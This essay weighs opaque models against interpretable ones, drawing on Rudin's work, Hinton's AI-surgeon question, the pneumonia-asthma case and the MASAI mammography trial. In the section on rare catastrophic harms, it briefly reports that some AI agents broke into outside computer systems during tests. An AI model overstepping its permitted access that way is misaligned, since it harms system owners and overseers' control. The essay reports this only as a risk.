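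It is harder to say how much accuracy someone would give up by refusing to use TabPFN. The researchers' main comparison rescaled the scores on each data set so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make a tiny difference in AUC look like a large lead. The other methods in the headline results were also mostly black boxes, so TabPFN's lead over them doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. To measure that, researchers would have to compare TabPFN with the best modern readable models, on columns prepared with equal care, and report the difference in plain accuracy or AUC. If outcomes are as noisy as they are in recidivism, even a perfect method may have little accuracy left to gain. On cleaner data, TabPFN could plausibly outperform readable models by a margin not seen in Rudin's examples.

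### Images and other raw data

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data. She and her colleagues agree that neural networks currently have the advantage on images, sound and text, but they think researchers can make some of those networks interpretable.

Rudin's main example is a neural network that identifies birds. During training, the network picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or patch of feathers. Given a new picture, it scores how closely each part resembles the prototypes, then adds up the weighted scores for each species. In one case it recognises a clay-coloured sparrow, mainly by its head, throat and feathers. The user sees the comparisons that the network actually used. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, though harder to train.

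Another method from Rudin's group, called concept whitening, rearranges one layer of an image network so that each direction in it stands for a chosen concept, such as "bed" or "airplane". According to her slides, the altered network is about as accurate as a standard one. Developers must supply example pictures of each concept.

These designs make one stage of the network easier to follow and leave much of the rest opaque. The bird network shows which two heads it matched, but an ordinary deep network still calculates how similar they are. A birdwatcher can't tell from the display whether the match was based on the shape of the beaks or the colour of the sky behind them. Steerling-8B, the language model that scores named concepts, has the same limitation. Rudin and colleagues distinguish between models whose whole calculation a person can follow and models that people can only partly understand,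 and their image networks are of the second kind. These networks are good evidence that a model can be made partly transparent with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has produced a model for photographs that is as easy to follow as a four-line rule list.

Rudin accepts black boxes in some cases. Even in high-stakes projects, she would let analysts use them to find out what accuracy is possible before building a readable model to match it. She and her colleagues also exempt low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and outputs that people can verify. These exemptions would cover a Go program, a proof that Lean has checked, and an AlphaFold structure that a crystallographer is about to test. Rudin and her colleagues say a self-driving car would not be exempt, however reliable, because after a crash people would need to know what went wrong. The exemptions would not cover a bail decision either,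 because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail over a high score, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have been arrested if released.

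## Medicine and the surgeon question

Medical decisions can be as serious as bail decisions, but doctors usually learn more about how theirs turned out. Hospitals know which patients recovered, and researchers can assign patients to different treatments at random, which courts rarely do with defendants. This makes it easier to argue in medicine than in criminal justice that a good record can replace an explanation.

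### Hinton's question

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three builders of AlexNet, asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer. They could choose a black-box AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, replied that people should talk about the other 10%. If the AI surgeon had learned mostly from data on white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients, and the right choice of surgeon would then depend on the patient.

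Suppose that the AI surgeon cures 95% of one group, which makes up 80 of every 100 patients, and 70% of the other 20. It then cures 76 + 14 = 90 patients, the rate Hinton stipulated. But if the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human. A hospital that sent each group to the surgeon who was better for it would cure 76 + 16 = 92.

In *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, the philosopher Christopher Blunt analyses the exchange and points out that the two cure rates don't show how far the surgeons' failures overlap. If only the severity of the cancer matters, the AI surgeon may fail with the worst 10% of cases and the human with the worst 20%, and everyone should choose the AI. But the AI surgeon might fail with unusual tumours, because they were rare in its training data, while the human fails with small ones. Someone with a large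 tumour in an odd place would then be better off with the human. The human's 80% is also an average over many surgical teams. Some may cure more than 90% of their patients, and others may have poor figures because they accept the hardest cases.

Blunt accepts that someone who knows only the two averages should choose the AI surgeon. Hospitals could find out which patients it fails by counting its results for each kind of patient, without knowing how it works. So Crawford's objection is mainly to averages, since a transparent surgeon could have the same uneven record. But opacity makes the unevenness harder to anticipate, and counting failures takes time. If a hospital operates on 50 patients from a small group, a 90% cure rate means about five failures and an 80% rate means about ten. Chance alone could easily hide a difference of that size.

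Hinton also asked about a ban, but few critics of black boxes want one in a case like his. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, and Hinton's example doesn't include an interpretable model.

### The missing third option

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin object to that omission in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). They describe a session at the 2018 NeurIPS conference where a speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of causing the patient's death, and a robot surgeon that would answer no questions but had a 2% chance of failure. All but one of those who raised their hands chose the robot. Rudin and Radin asked why the robot had to be a black box.

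The question is fair, but it helps the patient only if somebody can build a transparent robot that operates as well as a black-box one. A surgeon works largely from what she sees, and neural networks have their clearest advantage with images. Research on mammograms (breast X-rays) gives some idea of the gap between transparent and black-box models. Regina Barzilay of MIT, Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and their colleagues built Mirai, a neural network that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. Rudin's group then built AsymMirai, which bases its estimate on places where the left and right breasts look different. In 2024 they reported AUCs of 0.79 for AsymMirai and 0.84 for Mirai for cancers within one year, and 0.66 and 0.71 for cancers within five years.

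AsymMirai is only partly transparent, because it still uses a deep network to convert the images into the features it compares. Even with that network, it is somewhat less accurate than Mirai. Rudin and Radin are right that Hinton's two options aren't the only ones, but in medical imaging the third option, an interpretable model, may have a lower cure rate than the black box.

### The case for tested but unexplained tools

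Doctors often use treatments that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that opaque AI departs less from ordinary medicine than it seems to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London thinks medical theories are so often incomplete or mistaken that we should trust careful tests of whether something works more than good explanations of why it should.

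A trial from the 1980s supports him. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, but when researchers finally tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma give a more general account of trust in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). In their view a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability:

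- Developers have checked that the program does what they designed it to do and that its results match known cases.
- Its results hold up when researchers vary the assumptions or the data.
- It, or methods like it, have a record of success.
- Experts in the subject have contributed to it and judged its results.

None of this requires anyone to follow the algorithm's steps. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency would remove the need for such evidence. If doctors trust a black box because a second program explains it, they need a reason to trust the second program. But Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do. A reliable program may predict that an operation will add a year to a patient's life, and the patient may still reasonably refuse the operation.

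Supporters of black boxes also argue that human experts are opaque. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes Hinton writing a "2" and asking what makes it a two. Whatever feature people name, he says, he can produce a two that lacks it. He thinks radiologists recognise tumours in much the same way. People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

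John Zerilli and three colleagues build on this kind of evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They suspect that many people apply a double standard, demanding an account of an algorithm's inner workings but accepting a doctor's or a judge's stated reasons. Those reasons may be rationalisations, and nobody can inspect the brain that produced them. They think we should hold algorithms and humans to about the same standard.

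Physicians make similar comparisons in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. Isaac Kohane of Harvard says much of medicine is already a black box, resting on publications that few doctors read in detail. The cardiologist Eric Topol asks whether we will "hold machines hostage to being explainable" before doctors can use them. Barzilay notes that most clinicians don't understand how an MRI scanner works either.

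The MRI scanner is a weak comparison because engineers and physicists understand how it works and can repair it. A doctor who relies on a scan is relying on their knowledge, but there may be nobody who can explain how a neural network reached its output.

London's comparison with drugs is better, but it has limits too. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and patients' bodies work in broadly similar ways. A predictive model depends on patterns in records and scans, which partly reflect how each hospital treats its patients and what equipment it has. A result from one hospital is therefore less likely to hold in another. Drugs also have to pass trials before doctors can prescribe them, whereas Kohane's main worry about medical AI is that nobody really knows how well the new models work. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on two articles for doctors,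 told the University of Toronto that most such tools are "not reasonably subject" to the kind of testing that drugs get. If he were right, London's argument would be much weaker, because the trials made unexplained drugs acceptable.

There are also good reasons to treat people and algorithms differently. A surgeon can answer follow-up questions, and a court or medical board can hold her responsible. Mistakes vary from doctor to doctor but are the same in every copy of a model. Developers can also choose how a model is built, which nobody can do with a surgeon's brain. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. A hospital can therefore consistently ask more of a model than of a surgeon, especially where a more transparent model is available, though these differences don't show that a human who cures fewer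 patients is the better choice.

### What a pneumonia model learned about asthma

The argument from reliability depends on tests measuring the right thing. In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

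One of the other methods learned readable rules from the same kind of data. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept their death rate low.

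A test set can't reveal this. Suppose that pneumonia kills 11% of patients overall. It would kill 20% of those with asthma if they stayed at home, but kills only 5% of them in intensive care. The test cases come from the same hospitals as the records, so both contain only the 5% rate, and a model that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 20%. David Cox had warned Breiman about predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, and here following the model's advice would have created such conditions.

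Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, recounts the episode with his colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They were sure that the network had learned the same pattern about asthma, because it was trained on data from the same patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might have learned other false lessons that the rules hadn't revealed, so they decided it was too risky to use on patients.

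The 2015 paper presents a readable model of a different kind, which adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Each *f* is a curve or a short table learned from the training data, so a doctor can see the effect of age on a graph. When the researchers trained this model on records of about 14,000 patients, it too learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it found similar patterns for some other long-term conditions. A doctor could see the mistake and set asthma's contribution to zero. The model had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest. Ordinary logistic regression now reached 0.84, so the network's large lead in the 1990s may have been partly due to how researchers had prepared the data.

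Readability alone was not enough in this case, which people often cite as proof that medicine needs readable models. The readable model learned the false lesson too, and someone who knew about intensive care had to notice it. A team with a neural network could also have found the mistake by comparing predictions with and without asthma, if they had thought to do so. A randomised trial of sending low-risk patients home would have exposed the problem as well, but some patients with asthma might have died in it. The readable model let doctors find the mistake before they put anyone at risk.

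### Scans that reveal their hospital

Image classifiers can score well for a different bad reason. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH scans.

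Because of this difference, a program could do well without examining the lungs. If it rated every Mount Sinai scan as riskier than every NIH scan, it would have an AUC of 0.86. The hospital is easy to identify, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of scans. For example, technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style and position vary between hospitals. Scans from portable machines, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move, also look different.

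Training only adjusts weights to reduce the error, so a network can use a metal marker in the scan as readily as a shadow on the lung if the marker helps to predict pneumonia. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.93 on new scans from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, but 0.82 on scans from a third hospital, in Indiana. It had evidently learned something about pneumonia, but the first score overstated how much.

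Zech and colleagues discovered this drop by testing the network somewhere else, without needing to understand how it worked. That counts in favour of Durán and Jongsma, who ask for this sort of evidence. But the test in Indiana didn't show which shortcut was responsible. The researchers looked for one using heat maps, which highlighted the corners of the images, where the markers usually are. Heat maps are post-hoc explanations and can mislead. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, complained to Undark that people often choose the picture that looks like what they wanted to see. Here the heat maps at least gave the researchers a possible shortcut to test.

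Some hospitals have bought tools without such a test. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that a widely used sepsis-prediction program had an AUC of just 0.63 when outside researchers examined it. Outsiders couldn't read the program because its maker, the records company Epic, kept the formula secret, not because the model was too complex. It was a form of logistic regression.

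### Randomised trials of mammography

The best evidence for an opaque tool in medicine comes from MASAI, a trial of AI in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. For one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure in Europe. For the other, the radiologists had help from Transpara, a commercial AI system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain how it worked:

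1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. After reading the images, they turned on marks that showed where the system had found something suspicious.
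4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often aggressive.

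| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

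Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group, counting interval cancers, and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably not about to cause symptoms, and would have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but some cancers grow so slowly that treating them does only harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous kind of pre-invasive growth, which is reassuring. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

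MASAI's black box also had much less authority than Hinton's surgeon. Transpara marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them. If the system had made the decisions, about 400 more women would have been called back. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing radiologists with AI.

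Some medical AI does work alone. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a specialist reviewing its result. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. This is closer to Hinton's example, although the system only decides who should see a specialist and does not perform surgery.

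When an AI system marks a spot on a mammogram, doctors can check it without knowing why the system chose it. A radiologist can look at the spot, and a laboratory can examine a tissue sample. A cancer that the system misses is harder to notice. Only one radiologist reads an examination that the system gives a low score, and she knows that the score is low. Sánchez cites experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion or overlooked a cancer. MASAI's results include any such mistakes, and radiologists with AI still did better overall, which is a good reason to test the doctor and the program together.

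A trial is worthwhile because a program can be approved and widely used without helping radiologists. American regulators approved the first computer program for marking suspicious spots on mammograms in 1998, and most American clinics eventually used one. These older programs relied largely on features that engineers had designed by hand, so they were somewhat easier to understand than Transpara. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared radiologists' results with and without the programs in more than 300,000 women and found no benefit. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the programs and 87.3% without.

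Transpara's advantage over readable methods is therefore hard to quantify, but no readable program has come close to MASAI's results. German data also suggest that those results weren't a fluke. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that, in a study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI support. That study was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI.

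### When the patients or the equipment change

MASAI showed that radiologists in southwest Sweden found more cancers with less work when they used version 1.7 of Transpara on images from one make of scanner. Nobody needed to understand the network to show this. But because nobody knows exactly what its scores depend on, nobody can predict whether the scores will be as good with another scanner, so hospitals have to measure it.

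Such measurements have already revealed problems with similar tools. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested an algorithm on images from three kinds of scanner. The algorithm's performance varied so much that setting a separate threshold for flagging examinations from each kind of scanner cut the number flagged by almost a third. Even then, the algorithm alone did worse than the programme's usual method of two radiologists and a conference.

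*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system in the British health service. On about 116,000 past mammograms, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first radiologist to read the images detected 43.7%. The researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones (a distribution shift) that the researchers had to change the system's threshold, a problem that the test on past cases had not revealed.

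The software changes as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the MASAI system with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better with interval cancers. It is probably an improvement. But under MASAI's rules the top score decides which women get a second radiologist. A hospital that installs the new version is therefore using a procedure that the trial didn't test, whereas a drug company can't rely on an old trial after changing a molecule.

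Using AI may also change how well doctors perform. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists with AI found about 20% more cancers, and by the end the figure was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the system. Over a longer period, doctors could instead lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After they had used AI routinely, they found growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline.

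Crawford's question about who is in the failing 10% also remains open for MASAI, because the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The British study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. Answering the question for another tool or country requires more data of this kind, whether or not the model is interpretable.

A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Each site will use one of several approved AI tools, chosen at random, according to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*. One group of women will get the usual two readers. In a second group, the AI will look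 for cancers after a human reader has finished, and in a third it will assess the images first. Because the trial covers several tools and many more hospitals, the researchers should be able to tell how much the benefit depends on the product or place.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, wants hospitals that use it to keep monitoring the results, because the effect of AI may differ between screening programmes and change over time.

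## How large a gap would be enough

Hinton's imaginary AI surgeon cures ten more patients in every hundred than a human surgeon, which most people would call a large advantage. On tables of credit or criminal records, black boxes outperform the best readable models by a few points at most, and often not at all. The gap needed to make opacity acceptable varies from case to case, but we can say what it depends on.

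### Why there is no single number

Researchers measure performance in units that don't convert into each other. AlphaZero led Stockfish by 52 Elo points, AlphaFold 2 beat its nearest rival by almost 2 ångströms, and Mirai had an AUC 0.05 higher than AsymMirai. Even percentages can mislead, because going from 80% to 90% correct halves the errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them. The value of a gain also depends on the task, since ten extra cures are worth more than ten extra clicks on an advertisement.

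The gap measured on benchmarks may also differ from the gap in use. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020) examines outcome reasoning, the practice of judging an algorithm only by its results. It argues that benchmark contests don't provide a foundation for using an algorithm in the real world. It identifies a large class of prediction problems for which outcome reasoning is unsuitable, and another for which people can rely on it.

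Rudin gives an example of a model that failed in use. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed machine-learning estimates of air quality from a company called BreezoMeter. The estimates described the air as "ideal" for outdoor activities when people's cars were covered in ash. The American government's free air-quality index would have been reliable. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong because BreezoMeter's model is secret. Knowing the model's average accuracy before the fires, whatever it was, would not have helped someone decide whether to go for a run during them.

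Opacity can be a problem even if the model never fails in this way. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. If she can read the model, she can see whether it already accounts for this and adjust its estimate accordingly. With a black box, as Rudin points out, she has to guess how much to adjust the score.

### A rule for comparing two models

These considerations fit into one inequality. It is only an illustration, not a published standard. Accept the black box if

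measured gap > *q*₁*D*₁ − *q*₂*D*₂ + *k*

The measured gap is the black box's lead over the best transparent model in tests. *q*₁ is the chance that the black box has a hidden fault that will show up in use, and *D*₁ is how far its performance would then drop. *q*₂ and *D*₂ are the same quantities for the transparent model. *k* is the value of being able to contest decisions, correct them and learn from them, in the same units as the gap.

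The rule comes from comparing the models' expected scores in use. If a model scores 90% in tests but has a 20% chance of a fault that would lower its score by 30 points, its expected score is 90 − 0.2 × 30 = 84%. The black box is the better choice if its expected score exceeds the transparent model's by more than *k*.

In the surgeon example the gap is 10 points. Suppose that a hidden fault would cut the black box's cure rate from 90% to 60%, that the alternative has no hidden faults, and that nobody cares about explanations, so *k* is zero. The black box is then the better choice if 10 > 30*q*₁, so *q*₁, the chance of a hidden fault, must be below one third. If the gap were one point, *q*₁ would have to be below about 3%. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of a hidden fault for other values.

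| Measured gap | Fault costs 10 points | Fault costs 30 points | Fault costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 points | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 point | 10% | 3% | 2% |

Nobody knows *q*₁ exactly, but people often don't need to. A hospital choosing between the two surgeons only has to decide whether the chance of a serious hidden fault is below a third. Someone who wants to replace a readable credit model to gain one point has to be confident that the chance is below 3%, which takes much better evidence.

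The other terms can also change the answer. If the hospital thinks being able to explain and correct mistakes is worth four points, the limit for a ten-point gap falls from 33% to 20%, and a one-point gap is never enough. But transparent models can have hidden faults too, as the readable pneumonia model's mistake about asthma showed. If the transparent model has a 10% chance of a fault that loses 30 points, the black box's limit for a ten-point gap rises from 33% to 43%.

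A fault that lowers the cure rate by 30 percentage points among a tenth of patients lowers the overall rate by only three points. Averages can hide harm in this way, as Crawford warned, so the rule works better if a hospital applies it to each group of patients separately.

### Making a hidden failure less likely

Passing a test under new conditions lowers a model's *q*₁. Suppose 20 of 100 black boxes have a serious hidden fault. A test at an unfamiliar hospital exposes 16 of the 20 and passes all 80 sound models. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are faulty, so the chance of a fault falls from 20% to about 5%. A second test that catches the same share of the remaining faults would lower it to about 1%. If a fault loses 30 points, one such test is more than enough to justify a black box when the gap is ten points, but both tests are needed when the gap is one point.

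This arithmetic works only if the second test can find faults that the first one missed. A thousand more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have revealed that a pneumonia network was relying on clues about where each scan came from. KataGo's long winning record was little evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for its blind spots. A randomised trial such as MASAI is stronger evidence because it rules out large faults that affect many of the patients in it, though the result becomes somewhat less certain if a hospital then installs different scanners.

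Checking the outputs can reduce *q*₁ much further, because a failure that someone catches is no longer hidden. Lean checks proofs, and researchers check AlphaFold's predictions against X-ray data. This only helps with errors that the check can catch, which may not include a cancer that an AI system leaves unmarked on a mammogram.

Monitoring mainly reduces *D*₁. If a fault causes a 30-point loss and goes unnoticed for a year, the average loss over that year is 30 points. If the hospital notices after a month and goes back to its old method, the average loss is 2.5 points. A ten-point gap would then outweigh even a fault that was certain to occur, provided that the hospital could repair the model or do without it afterwards. Monitoring doesn't help when nobody learns the right answer, as when a judge jails a defendant who would not have reoffended.

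These measures let people accept a black box without understanding it, but they take time and money, and a small lead over a readable model may not justify them. A readable model also needs testing, but it gives testers a better idea of what to look for.

### Small chances of very large harm

In the surgeon example, the worst possible fault lowers the cure rate by 90 points, because the rate can't fall below zero. But some systems can do harm far beyond the task they were built for. Suppose a black box running a power grid saves 10 million dollars a year compared with a readable program, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a blackout costing 50 billion dollars. The expected cost of the blackout is 50 million dollars a year, five times the saving. The black box would therefore be a bad choice, even though it would almost certainly outperform the readable program in any particular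 year.

Testing is much less helpful here. Engineers relying only on observation would need about 3,000 years of operation without a blackout, in one grid or spread over many, to be 95% sure that the yearly chance of one is below one in a thousand. They could simulate blackouts instead, but only the kinds they had thought of. Engineers usually limit the damage, for example by giving the program control over only a small part of the grid. Limiting the damage is harder with AI agents that need wide access to be useful, and some agents have already broken into outside computer systems during tests.

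The rule depends on the difference between *q*₁*D*₁ and *q*₂*D*₂, so a critic has to give some reason why the black box makes the catastrophe more likely. Otherwise, anyone could imagine a catastrophe, give it a tiny probability and use it to forbid almost anything, including a readable program. Refusing the black box may also be dangerous, if the black box would have prevented blackouts that the readable program allows. But where there is a specific reason for concern, such as an agent that has misbehaved in tests for reasons nobody can identify, the usual reply that the black box performs better on average is not enough.

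### Holm's cases and Rudin's two mandates

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a short defence of black boxes in 2019. When she informally asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided deep learning, most said that they didn't know how to interpret the results. She shared the concern to some extent. An engineer and an AI system may both predict that a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction in terms that others can evaluate. Still, she described three situations in which a black box is worth using:

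- A wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one. In her own field, researchers spend long hours outlining the objects in microscope images by hand. A network that does it for them can get a few pixels wrong without doing any harm.
- The black box produces the best results available, even if mistakes are costly. Her examples were reading medical scans and, eventually, driving cars.
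- The black box gives people ideas to investigate. A network trained on photographs of the retina turned out to be able to tell men from women, a difference nobody had noticed, and researchers set out to discover what it was.

Holm's second case, taken literally, sets the threshold at zero, since any lead makes the black box the best available. But she warned that this case assumes an ideal black box and a user who can define the best result unambiguously. Real systems may be biased, easily fooled or unreliable outside the conditions they were trained for. Under the rule, her threshold is zero only when *q*₁ and *k* are zero, and she didn't claim that they usually are.

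Rudin argues from the opposite side but reaches nearly the same threshold as Holm. Her first proposed mandate would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if there is an interpretable model that performs as well. Companies that sold one anyway could be held accountable, and she suggests treating such sales as a form of false advertising. The mandate would permit a black box that performs even slightly better. Rudin and Holm disagree about how often black boxes do perform better and who has to show it. Holm would let a scientist use the black box that gives the best results, while Rudin would make the company responsible for showing that no transparent model matches it.

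"The same level of performance" would be hard to enforce. In the FICO data, each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points depending on which part of the data the researchers tested. A company could probably find a measure and a test set on which its product led by half a point. Regulators could treat models as equal unless the difference is larger than chance would explain, or they could require a minimum lead. Rudin doesn't propose a minimum. She accepts that too broad a mandate could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help. To replace the income from selling individual predictions, she suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

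Her second mandate is weaker. It would let organisations introduce a black box but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. They would have to try such methods, and if they tried half-heartedly, they would risk public criticism when somebody else did better. The mandate sets no threshold for the gap in accuracy, but it would make organisations measure the gap, which has to be known before any threshold can be applied. For that reason it seems the more practical of the two, and it would be little burden to a company whose black box really is more accurate.

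### Measuring the price of interpretability

Some researchers have tried to define the gap mathematically. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat a model as something that a person reads in steps. For a linear formula, a step might change one coefficient. For a decision tree, it might add one question. The simplest measure of how hard a model is to read is the smallest number of steps needed to build it. The researchers then look for the model *m* that solves

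minimise error(*m*), subject to difficulty(*m*) ≤ *ℓ*

Solving this for every limit *ℓ* gives a curve of the lowest error achievable at each level of difficulty, which shows how much that error rises as the model is made simpler.

They illustrate their ideas with a formula that estimates a child's age from height and weight:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Height, weight and the error are all on a standardised scale. The average squared error is 2.04 with no inputs and 0.25 with both height and weight. The best formula that uses height alone has an error of about 0.42, calculated from the reported correlations. Dropping weight therefore raises the error by about 0.17.

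However, counting steps ignores how accurate the model is partway through the explanation. A reader who starts with the weight term will first learn that heavier children are younger, which is false, and the error is 4.74, worse than with no formula at all. A reader who starts with height gets a sensible first impression and an error of 1.13. Bertsimas and colleagues also show two decision trees, each with three questions and two errors, only one of which makes sense from the first question. They therefore develop measures that account for the model's accuracy at each step. The price of interpretability depends on which measure people choose, so it isn't a fixed property of the data.

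The price can even be negative. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = lowest error possible with the permitted models + extra error from learning on limited data

Restricting the choice to readable models can never reduce the first part, because all of those models were available before the restriction. But it can reduce the second, because an algorithm with fewer models to choose from is less likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the data.

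For example, suppose the best model of any kind has an error of 10% and the best readable one 12%. Learning from a small data set might add 5 points to the unrestricted model's error and 1 point to the readable one's, so the readable model would be more accurate, with an error of 13% against 15%. With far more data, the additions might shrink to 0.5 and 0.1 points, and the unrestricted model would be more accurate, with an error of 10.5% against 12.1%. Rudin's examples are therefore compatible with deep learning's successes, since her cases involve thousands of records, while AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games and language models learn from trillions of words. A gap measured today may also widen as an organisation collects more data.

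Dziugaite and colleagues simplify a great deal by treating every model as either interpretable or not, although people may disagree about particular cases. They also point out that finding the best model under a restriction can take much more computing power, which accuracy doesn't capture. Both papers help to measure the left-hand side of the rule, but whether a gap of two points is worth it depends on what people value.

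### What people say they would trade

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that an AI could be explained even if it performed accurately. Representative samples in the two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across a range of uses. An earlier sample gave a typical rating of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. They cared almost as much when told that the AI was 90% accurate as when told it was 60% accurate.

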